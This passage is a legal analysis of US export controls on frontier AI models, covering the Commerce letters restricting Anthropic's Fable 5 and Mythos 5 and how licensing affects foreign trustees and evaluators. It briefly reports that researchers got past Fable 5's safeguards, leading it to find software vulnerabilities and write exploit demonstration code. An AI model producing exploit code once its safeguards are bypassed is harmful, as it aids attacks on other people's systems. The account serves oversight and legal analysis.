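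### How an is-informed letter works

An is-informed letter takes effect immediately. Rozenshtein explains that BIS uses these letters to avoid the delay of public comment.

BIS can also impose a license requirement through an is-informed letter without sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licenses. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, made this point to a House committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026).

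An outsider can easily miss such a requirement. BIS does not publish the letters, and they do not change the control list, so a foreign evaluator who looked up the model's classification would find no sign of it. Four members of Congress had to ask Commerce whether other AI developers had received similar notices, in a letter dated June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

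Anthropic announced its letter within hours, but an overseer should not count on a public announcement to learn of one. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer, advises AI customers to get a contractual promise of prompt notice. A trust could ask the company for the same promise, and should make sure it covers later changes to a letter.

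### The release, the bypass and the shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), outside testers and Anthropic's own teams had already spent thousands of hours together trying to break Fable's safeguards. The outside testers included the US government, private organizations and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that evaluates advanced models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

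Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic considered this a minor failure. In its own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

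Officials took the bypass far more seriously. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described it as making a cyber weapon operable and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports a similar account from an administration official, who said the government first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's comparison with other models is more specific evidence than these accounts, but Anthropic also has the most to lose.

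The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get an individually validated license, which BIS grants on a specific application, before exporting or transferring either model. The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It expressly included deemed exports and was to last "until further notice". Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

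Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane. The company disabled both models for everyone, but its other models stayed available.

### How Commerce narrowed and then withdrew the order

Anthropic and the government then negotiated almost daily for two weeks. Lutnick sent two more letters, both to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown.

| Letter | What needed a license | What Commerce reserved |
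|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Every export or transfer of either model, and every release to a foreign person | The requirement would last until further notice |
| June 26 | The same, except for Mythos 5 when it went to listed entities, their foreign-national employees or Anthropic's foreign-national employees | Lutnick could change the list at any time |
| June 30 | Nothing | Commerce could reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments |

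The June 26 list, Annex A, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick called these institutions "trusted partners". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* confirms that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

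The June 30 letter ended the license requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), which cites Lutnick's announcement. The letter was conditional, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

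It is hard to tell what satisfied Commerce. Anthropic had trained a new classifier (an automated filter for dangerous requests) that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But Anthropic also reports that Commerce's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had led to the ban, extraordinarily strong.

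Lutnick also set out no criteria for bringing the requirement back. Spencer Fane points out that the June 30 letter contained no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. In a September interview, Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said the administration now trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked." That gives a company's lawyers little basis for predicting whether a foreign trustee will have access next month.

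### A military-intelligence rule applied worldwide

Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the June 12 letter, according to Mayer Brown. One was 15 CFR 744.22(b), which lets BIS inform a person that specific exports need a license. BIS can use it for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela.

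The letter covered everyone in Britain and Canada, although neither is among the countries the rule is about. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the choice of this provision odd for that reason, and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

Commerce has a reasonable answer to part of this, because diversion usually starts with a buyer who looks harmless. A Chinese intelligence unit that wanted Mythos 5 might use a front company in London or buy someone's login, and a requirement limited to the named countries would do little to stop either. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence a factual basis.

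But this answer, which works best for customers Anthropic could not identify, works badly for people it knew well, such as a British researcher on its staff or a foreign trustee whose background it had already checked. Commerce would have needed some reason to think those people, or someone using their access, might pass the model to a foreign military. The regulation also refers to "specific" exports, and an order that covers every export of a product to every country specifies only the product. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this ground.

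Section 744.22(b) also applies only if there is an export, so for ordinary users Commerce relied on its disputed view that prompting a model releases it. The Harvard Law Review essay adds a possible defense for Anthropic, which is that section 734.7 exempts software that is already widely available. That defense looks weak because Fable 5's millions of users could not obtain a copy of the model.

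### Interim controls without the usual process

The other ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the ECRA provision for interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It has no list of countries, so the geographic objection does not apply. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power.

The power is weak on procedure because it covers technology that the government has identified under section 4817(a), which calls for an interagency process with public notice and comment. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed that process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed Commerce to skip it.

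In his July testimony, Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that is-informed letters do not need one. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, many of which rest on Part 744 alone, but it does not explain how the models came to be an identified emerging technology under the statute.

The government could reply that interim controls would be useless if BIS had to finish a public process first, because an adversary would have months to get the technology. This is a sensible policy argument, but Congress wrote the identification step into the statute and included no exception for urgent cases. A court might still read such an exception into the word "interim".

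Commerce therefore had one authority that was simple to use but applied only to certain countries, and another that could apply worldwide but required a process Commerce had not followed. Citing both does not fix the defects of either, so to defend the whole order, Commerce would have needed at least one of them to support a worldwide requirement by itself.

A general complaint about the lack of public comment is weaker, because ECRA exempts Commerce's export-control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that normally requires agencies to invite comments and lets people challenge their decisions in court. A challenger would have a stronger case arguing that Commerce exceeded its authority under ECRA or violated the Constitution.

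The government had other legal options, but they also had problems. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in the temporary 0A521 to 0E521 series, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. An overseer could then at least look up the rule. The Treasury Department's sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but according to the Harvard Law Review essay, they would be an even weaker basis for the order. The sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

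### What Kessler told Congress

The four members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 were Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party. They requested answers to twelve questions by June 26. Besides the legal basis, they asked which evaluations Commerce had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

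At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global. When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to CAISI, another part of Commerce, which assesses AI models.

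This is the government's best account of its evidence. But if CAISI supplied the risk assessment, it is unclear how that assessment fits with the praise for Fable's safeguards that Anthropic attributes to CAISI's researchers. The assessment and the praise could both be right, since even the strongest available safeguards can be too weak for a model this capable. Kessler did not make that argument at the hearing, as far as the published account shows.

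Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of writing rules for everyone. Kessler expected more rules on the release of frontier models. For now, he pointed to a June 2 executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. He added that companies that ignored this process now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

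That remark makes the process sound less voluntary. Spencer Fane notes that the executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but a developer that declines to take part now has to consider that it might receive a letter like Anthropic's. Such a letter would cover the developer's foreign overseers as well as its customers.

### How the Legion LegalTech suit ended

Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order vacated. It had built its product on Fable 5, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The company said the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

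Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports a further argument, that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. That is largely true of the control list, but it would not have been enough to win, because section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license for items not on the list. The complaint also argued that Fable's outputs were informational materials, which the sanctions statute protects.

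Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its own lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court ruled on whether the June 12 letter was lawful. The next company to receive such a letter will have to decide whether to comply before it knows whether the order is lawful, and it will almost certainly comply because criminal penalties are possible.

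### What a foreign trustee could still read

The June 12 letter covered "the Mythos or Fable models" but did not mention test results, incident reports or other documents about them. A foreign trustee of a company under the same order would need a license to use the model, but not to read a report that the model had failed a safety test, unless the report contained technology controlled for some other reason.

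If the British trustee's company were fixing a bypass like the one Amazon found, she could read a report in San Francisco saying that the new filter stops the technique in 99 percent of cases, how many attempts the testers made, and which harmless requests the filter now blocks by mistake. She could not try the bypass herself. The report may be enough for her, but an evaluator whose job is to check the company's figures could no longer check them.

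Some cases are harder to place:

- **Prompting through an employee.** If the trustee tells an American engineer what to type and reads the answers on his screen, she is in effect using the model. Commerce treated remote use as an export, so counsel should assume that this arrangement needs a license too.
- **Watching a prepared demonstration.** Under the ordinary rules this is not an export. The letter's wording does not clearly change that, but a cautious company would show her a written account until BIS had confirmed it.
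- **Reading saved transcripts.** A transcript is not the model. But if Commerce's real concern was dangerous answers, as Mayer Brown thinks possible, a transcript of the model writing exploit code is close to what the order was meant to stop. The company should give her a summary or ask BIS.

The order did not stop a US citizen on the same board from using the model in San Francisco. Under its terms, Anthropic could have kept both models running for Americans in the United States if it had been able to identify them. A company can easily identify the Americans on a small board, since it knows who its trustees are.

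### Whether an overseer counted as an employee

The June 26 letter exempted listed entities "and their foreign national employees", as well as Anthropic's own foreign national employees, so a foreign national's exemption depended on their employer. The table shows how both letters apply to Mythos 5, assuming, as Commerce does, that using a model is an export.

| Person | From June 12 | From June 26 |
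|---|---|---|
| US citizen trustee in San Francisco | No license necessary | No license necessary |
| British trustee in San Francisco | License necessary | Still necessary, unless Anthropic or a listed entity employed her |
| British researcher on Anthropic's staff | License necessary | No license necessary |
| French evaluator at a US testing company | License necessary | No license necessary if the company was on the list |
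| Evaluator from a British government institute | License necessary | Still necessary, unless Commerce had listed the institute |

A trustee does not normally work for the company she oversees, so the exemption for Anthropic's employees would not have helped her. The exemption did not define "employee". A trustee might have argued that her fee or long appointment made her one, but the EAR's definition of a permanent and regular employee would have counted against her. Relying on such an argument would have been reckless while the letter threatened prosecution.

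The British trustee might have qualified if she also worked for an American bank on the list, because she would then literally have been one of its foreign-national employees. But Commerce had approved the bank as a trusted partner to use Mythos 5 for its own purposes. Inspecting the model for the trust would have extended the bank's exemption beyond that purpose, and the company should have asked Commerce first.

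If an outside US testing company was on the list, even its foreign staff could use Mythos 5. American staff in the United States at an unlisted company still needed no license, because releasing the model to them was not an export. But they may have had no access, because Anthropic was restoring the model only to institutions the government had approved.

From June 26, the exemption also let Anthropic's foreign researchers use Mythos 5, but they still needed a license for Fable 5, even though it was the same model with more safeguards.

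### What happened to foreign evaluators

AISI had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. On Commerce's reading of the rules, it would have needed a license to continue. There is no public record of what happened to its access during the 18 days, including whether it had a test under way on June 12, applied for a license or got one.

British ministers spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to exempt the United Kingdom. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* quotes a source close to President Trump as saying there was "zero chance" of that. This is the nearest evidence that anyone sought separate treatment for safety testing, but it does not show that anyone did, because the request was about British access in general.

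Similarly, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The think tank lists foreign AI safety institutes among the groups the restrictions shut out, and argues that this weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators need more access to help developers find problems such as the bypass that caused the dispute.

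Ending the license requirement did not restore everyone's access at once. On June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about international partners' access to Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a license for them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing the model until September.

The same month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to AISI, though comparable American organizations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic did not explain the decision and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier. British officials suspected that American companies were becoming protectionist. No public evidence connects the decision to an export order, and a company can withhold a model from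 an evaluator for many other reasons. But because is-informed letters are private, AISI could not have ruled one out by reading the regulations. An evaluator in this position should ask the company whether it has received one.

### Foreign staff and the talks about wider limits

The June 12 letter also cut off Anthropic's foreign researchers from the two models. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could bar some of the people a company needs to fix the flaw that worries the government.

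The share of engineers locked out was probably large, but some estimates of it are too high. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the labs' own engineers. But many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or have green cards, and the letter did not apply to them while they worked in the United States. The share therefore cannot be worked out from birthplace figures alone.

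The order may not have been an isolated idea. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models but left this out of the June 2 executive order because the industry objected. The report describes an internal government discussion, so counsel should not treat it as policy.

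National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from the same month, suggests a milder approach. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, and mentions help with vetting personnel. Just Security proposes a published framework for employees, with stricter checks for more sensitive access. Trustees and evaluators would benefit only if the government included them, and officials could easily leave them out, as they did in the June 26 letter, which covers only employees.

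### OpenAI's government-screened release

On June 26, the day Commerce partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The administration had asked it to limit the launch. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step toward wider availability, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal, according to Sobhan.

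OpenAI described the limit as a response to a request, and there is no public sign that it received an is-informed letter. A request does not create a license requirement, so a foreign trustee could lawfully examine the model if the ordinary rules allowed it. The company might still keep her away from the model to avoid upsetting officials while it negotiated a wider release. If it does, she should ask whether the restriction comes from a legal order or from the company's own caution, because the board can overrule the company but not a legal order.

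## Use an exception, apply for a license or ask for a ruling

If a disclosure may need a license, counsel should first look for a license exception, because the company can use one without applying. If none fits, the company has to apply to BIS for a license. If counsel cannot tell whether the disclosure needs a license, they can ask BIS for a ruling, but the answer may take longer than a license would.

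### License exceptions that could fit an overseer

A company that uses an exception certifies that it has met every condition. BIS's *Part 740* allows the agency to suspend any exception without notice and rules out exceptions when a party to the transaction is on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. Four exceptions could apply to overseers.

The exception for **Technology and Software under Restriction (TSR)** covers technology that needs a license for national-security reasons only. The control-list entry must show that TSR is available, and the destination must be in Country Group B, which includes the United Kingdom and Singapore. BIS's *Technology and software under restriction (TSR)* also requires the recipient to promise in writing, before receiving the technology, not to release it without authorization to nationals of certain countries,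 including China.

The rule's term for the recipient is "importer", which does not naturally describe a trustee reading a document in San Francisco. But the rule also exempts companies from reporting releases to foreign nationals in the United States, so it was plainly written with such releases in mind. A trustee or advisor can give the promise in a letter, and must then keep it in board meetings, including with a fellow trustee who is a Chinese citizen.

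E, the trust member whose country is Singapore, could not read the biology transcript under TSR, because BIS controls pathogen technology to prevent the spread of biological weapons. TSR is more useful for ordinary computer or semiconductor technology. BIS also controls the most advanced chips for regional stability, which can rule out TSR.

One part of the **Governments (GOV)** exception covers items for official use by agencies of "cooperating governments", which include the United Kingdom and Singapore. The agencies must use the items within the territory of a cooperating government. eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* lists the exclusions, among them cybersecurity items, controlled encryption items and anything under nuclear nonproliferation controls.

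The UK AI Security Institute could meet the basic test in London because it is part of the British government. A private trustee could not, nor could a university laboratory that merely receives government money. If the institute's evaluator wants to work in San Francisco, counsel should ask BIS whether that meets the territorial condition.

GOV also covers items for official use by US agencies, including use by contractors who give them technical support. These contractors must work in a government facility or under a government employee's direct supervision. An outside expert helping CAISI, Commerce's testing body, might qualify, but she could not use the same material to advise the company's trustees, because the exception covers only the agency's official use.

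**Temporary exports (TMP).** Section 740.9 lets a US person take technology abroad while traveling, if she protects it from unauthorized access, for example with passwords and a secure connection. Member B, the British citizen with a green card, counts as a US person and could use TMP to carry a controlled document to London. D probably could not use it to receive the document in Paris, because she lives there and is not traveling.

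A foreign person can use this provision only as an employee of a US person, and only for technology she is already allowed to receive. TMP therefore does not help a British trustee without a green card. It also does not allow B to show the document to anyone in London.

**Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)**, the exception in section 740.22, covers the intrusion-software entries and expressly includes deemed exports. It excludes people from embargoed countries and restricts disclosures to some foreign governments. It is also unavailable if the company knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without the owner's permission.

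ACE is probably the best way to let E read a report that explains how the company's model develops exploits. Unlike GOV, it could also cover a British government evaluator who receives the same report.

| Exception | Foreign trustee | Outside advisor | Foreign government evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSR | Yes, for eligible technology and with a written promise | Same as a trustee | Same as a trustee |
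| GOV | No | Only while supporting a US agency | Yes, for a cooperating government's official use in its territory |
| TMP | No, unless a US person employs her | Same as a trustee | Same as a trustee |
| ACE | Usually, for cybersecurity items | Usually, for cybersecurity items | Depends on the government |

None of the four lets E read the biology transcript in San Francisco. If she needs the working steps and not just a summary, the company has to apply for a license.

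### How to apply for a deemed-export license

An application for E would involve five steps:

1. **Register.** The company opens an account in SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system.
2. **Describe the technology.** It gives the ECCN and attaches a letter explaining what the technology is, what form it takes, where and why E will use it, and whether similar technology is available abroad. The letter should also set limits, such as which pathogens and which stages of production the transcripts cover.
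3. **Describe the person.** It names E as the recipient and Singapore as the country, and gives her citizenships, residencies, immigration status and résumé. It should state that she is a trustee, since the reviewers will expect an employee.
4. **Describe the safeguards.** The technology control plan says who will give her the transcripts, where she will read them, whether she can take notes, and how the company will end her access.
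5. **Answer questions.** The company should have an expert available who can explain the material to the reviewers.

BIS reviews the application with the Defense, Energy and State departments as appropriate. ECRA also requires the licensing process to assess a proposed export's effect on the US defense industrial base, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Showing E a transcript would hardly affect that base, but the company should still say so in its letter.

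BIS has nine days to take its first steps, such as referring the application to other agencies. Those agencies then have 30 days to make a recommendation, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and, if necessary, to a more senior committee. In fiscal year 2023, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, and 45 went on to the more senior level.

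The government is supposed to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days. The 90-day count pauses in a few situations, including while BIS waits for the applicant to answer a question, so an incomplete answer can extend the process beyond the statutory limit.

### How long a license takes

BIS's recent figures cover license applications of every kind:

| Period | Applications processed | Average time | Outcome |
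|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | 40,765 | 37 days | 87% approved, 11% returned, 2% denied |
| Fiscal year 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days | 85% approved, 13% returned, 2% denied |
| Calendar year 2024 | Not stated | 60 days | Not stated |
| Calendar year 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days | Not stated |

The figures come from BIS's *FY 2022 Annual Report*, *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* and *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The latest report has no separate numbers for deemed exports, and the most recent deemed-export statistics BIS lists cover 2018 to 2022, before the slowdown.

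BIS may return an application rather than deny it if documents are missing, an exception already covers the export or another agency has jurisdiction, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023). But for an overseer with a deadline, a return after six weeks for a missing document may be as bad as a denial.

BIS points out that 62 days is well under the 90-day limit and close to the 2024 average, while critics compare it with the 38 days of 2023. A July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, and says that Commerce had lost about a fifth of its staff. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) puts processing times at their highest in more than 30 years.

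Both sides describe the average correctly, but it leaves out applications that are still pending. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports applications pending for one to two years. That survey concerns trade with China, so it is weak evidence of how long a license for a trustee from Singapore would take. Licensing for allied countries can also be slow. Chip licenses for countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

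An overseer rarely has that long. If E received the test results 30 days before a release, the earliest the June executive order contemplates for the government, and the company applied for a license that day, the license would arrive, on average, 32 days after the release.

The company should therefore apply before the transcript exists. It can define the technology by subject, for example as any production technology for named pathogens that appears in tests of its models. BIS normally issues licenses for four years, so one license could cover several releases. The company will need another license if a later test concerns a pathogen that the first one doesn't cover.

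BIS may be reluctant to accept a description of material that nobody has generated yet, so the company could include transcripts from an earlier model to show reviewers what to expect. The company can also request emergency processing, but BIS may not treat a product launch as an emergency.

### How to get an answer in advance

A company that is unsure about the rules can ask BIS for two kinds of written answer. A formal classification identifies an item's ECCN or confirms that the item is EAR99. An advisory opinion interprets the regulations for a particular set of facts.

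| | Classification | Advisory opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Are these unpublished weights EAR99? | Would this evaluator's session with activations be a release? |
| How to ask | Through SNAP-R, with technical details | In writing, with all the relevant facts |
| Official time limit | 14 days | 30 days |
| Main limit | Does not authorize an export or decide whether a particular person needs a license | Covers only the facts described and does not commit BIS to grant a license |

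BIS far exceeds the official time limit for classifications. They took an average of 141 days in fiscal year 2022 and 201 days in fiscal year 2023, more than five times the average for a license that year. A company that waits for a classification before applying for a license could therefore spend most of a year on the two steps.

Exporters may classify their own items, so in most cases the company doesn't have to wait for a ruling. Counsel should record the reasons for its classification and, if a mistake would be serious, ask BIS to confirm it. If the reasons are weak and the material is dangerous, the company should withhold the material until BIS answers.

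An advisory opinion suits the harder questions about overseers, such as whether a trustee counts as an employee. Companies relied for years on BIS's opinions about cloud software, but Commerce departed from the reasoning in those opinions in its June letter to Anthropic. An opinion is good evidence that a company acted in good faith, but it does not prevent BIS from changing the rule.

The company files a commodity jurisdiction request with the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls to find out whether an item falls under the State Department's jurisdiction, because neither of the other procedures settles that question. The Directorate makes the final decision. A transcript about a pathogen modified as a weapon would be a good candidate for such a request.

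Counsel can call or email BIS with a simple question, such as which form to use. BIS staff answered 35,516 such inquiries in fiscal year 2025. A telephone answer is useful guidance, but the company should not treat it as permission to release controlled technology.

### Penalties and voluntary disclosure

The maximum civil penalty for each violation of the EAR is a fixed amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount, which Commerce adjusts for inflation, was $374,474 in 2025. That September, BIS imposed this amount on Hallewell Ventures for one violation, the unlicensed reexport of an aircraft to Russia.

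A company usually doesn't charge a trustee to see a transcript, so the fixed amount is likely to matter more than the transaction value. If a company showed a controlled transcript to three foreign trustees without the license it needed for each, BIS could count three violations, with a combined maximum fine of about $1.12 million at the 2025 rate. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which could cost a developer with customers abroad far more than the fine.

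A willful violation is a crime, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. An executive who knows that E needs a license and gives her the transcript anyway risks these penalties.

Deemed-export penalties are rare compared with penalties for shipping goods. BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025, and none of those in its report is clearly a deemed-export case. In 2014, Intevac, a California equipment maker, agreed to pay $115,000 to settle charges that included a deemed export to a Russian employee and a transfer to China. Intevac had applied for a license for the employee but, while the application was pending, left him with an account through which he could view and print controlled technology.

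An AI company could easily make the same mistake with an overseer. If it applies for E's license in March, it must keep the controlled transcripts out of her board folder until BIS approves the application.

A company that discovers a violation can report it to BIS's Office of Export Enforcement. For a significant violation, it sends a short initial notice and normally has 180 days to complete the full account. Disclosure can reduce the penalty considerably, but only if BIS receives it before the government learns of the violation from another source. Since 2023, BIS has treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant possible violation as an aggravating factor.

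Disclosure does not guarantee leniency, and a willful violation can still lead to prosecution. The company should stop sharing the material and get legal advice before it recalls or forwards any copies, because further dealings with those copies can be a separate violation under General Prohibition 10.

### How a control on models could return

BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026, but the government has at least four ways to control models again.

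**A temporary 0Y521 entry.** "0Y521" stands for the temporary series 0A521 to 0E521. BIS has not taken up Mayer Brown's suggestion to use it for today's AI models. Such an entry generally requires a license for every country except Canada. C, the Canadian trustee in Toronto, could keep her access, but the British trustee would need a license. TSR, TMP and ACE would not be available unless BIS named them in the entry, and the part of GOV for foreign governments would not apply either.

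BIS has used the series for AI before. In January 2020, it began controlling certain software that trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite and aerial images. It extended the control twice, then let it expire in January 2023. A temporary entry can therefore last three years, long enough to affect several generations of models.

**A rule on emerging technology.** The government could also complete the public process under section 4817 of ECRA, which Commerce did not follow for Anthropic's models. BIS had identified 46 technologies under that section by September 2023, and all but one of the resulting controls were multilateral. BIS said in its 2025 report that it expected its recent work to lead to new controls on critical technologies, but it did not name AI models among them.

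A company would probably have time to comment on such a rule. It could ask for separate treatment of deemed exports, which BIS invited comments on in its 2024 rule on quantum technology. The government might also decide to be stricter. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General warned that exempting deemed exports of chip technology posed a significant risk of unauthorized release to China's military.

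A new letter is the fastest route, and it remains open for Anthropic and every other developer. Spencer Fane notes that the terms of Anthropic's commitments have not been disclosed, so an overseer cannot easily judge whether the company is close to breaching them.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill, was still pending in the Senate at last report. Even if it passed before lapsing in January, BIS would still have to decide which models and users to cover.

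A company can prepare for all four routes in much the same way. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find out which foreign nationals can reach a frontier model, including indirectly through other software, and to record when they suspend access. To cover overseers, a company would need to check board portals and evaluation tools as well as direct accounts.

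The company should also keep a draft license application for each foreign overseer, with a current résumé, residency history and technology control plan. The draft should list using the model separately from reading about it, so the company can request the access the overseer most needs. If BIS imposes a license requirement, the company can add the terms of the new control and file within a day or two.

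## Arrange oversight when some members are foreign nationals

A license or an exception determines what one overseer may see. But a trust or board must make decisions as a group, and some members may be legally allowed to see more of a file than others. How a company should handle this depends on which decisions the group makes and what access the company has promised it.

### The bodies that could face the question

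Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest real counterpart to the invented five-member trust. Through a special class of stock, it elects the directors who will make up a majority of the company's board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing. Neil Buddy Shah (the chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs held four of the Trust's five seats on October 21, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). The fifth trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to join Anthropic as an executive.

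Neither Kahn nor Anthropic's July announcement of Bernanke's appointment gives any trustee's citizenship. Some trustees' careers suggest what it might be, but counsel should ask every trustee the same questions rather than guess from a biography.

The Trust's best-documented right is to be notified of certain actions that could significantly alter Anthropic, which Anthropic has promised to do. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares as examples that require advance notice. A foreign trustee can usually receive such a notice without a license, because a statement that the company plans to transfer a model is not technology.

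The trustees also advise the board and management on critical decisions about AI risk, which requires more information than a notice contains. Neither of Anthropic's two announcements mentions a right to read test results or use a model. The trust agreement may include one, but it was not public when loops wrote in early October.

Much of what trustees learn may come through conversation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a design that combines some independence with a close working relationship between trustees and the company. Informal access is easy to give but is the kind most likely to bypass an export check, since an engineer who explains an unpublished method over lunch may be releasing technology.

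Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. If export law kept a document from one member, the other would have to review it alone. Location could matter as much as citizenship. Novartis has its headquarters in Switzerland, so if Narasimhan received a controlled file at his office there, Anthropic would have exported it to Switzerland regardless of his citizenship.

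OpenAI's equivalent body is the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board. Fortune (2024) reports that the committee gained the authority in 2024 to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. It oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the business, OpenAI Group PBC, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that Paul Christiano is joining. Christiano, who has worked at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, will also observe the Group's board without a vote.

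A committee that can delay a launch has a strong claim to see the test results before it decides. A foreign member who had to wait two months for an export license could miss the only decision for which she needed the results. Members of an advisory council have a weaker claim, because they have no vote and see only what management sends them unless their appointment letters entitle them to more. A foreign expert should therefore settle the export question in her appointment letter before she joins a council.

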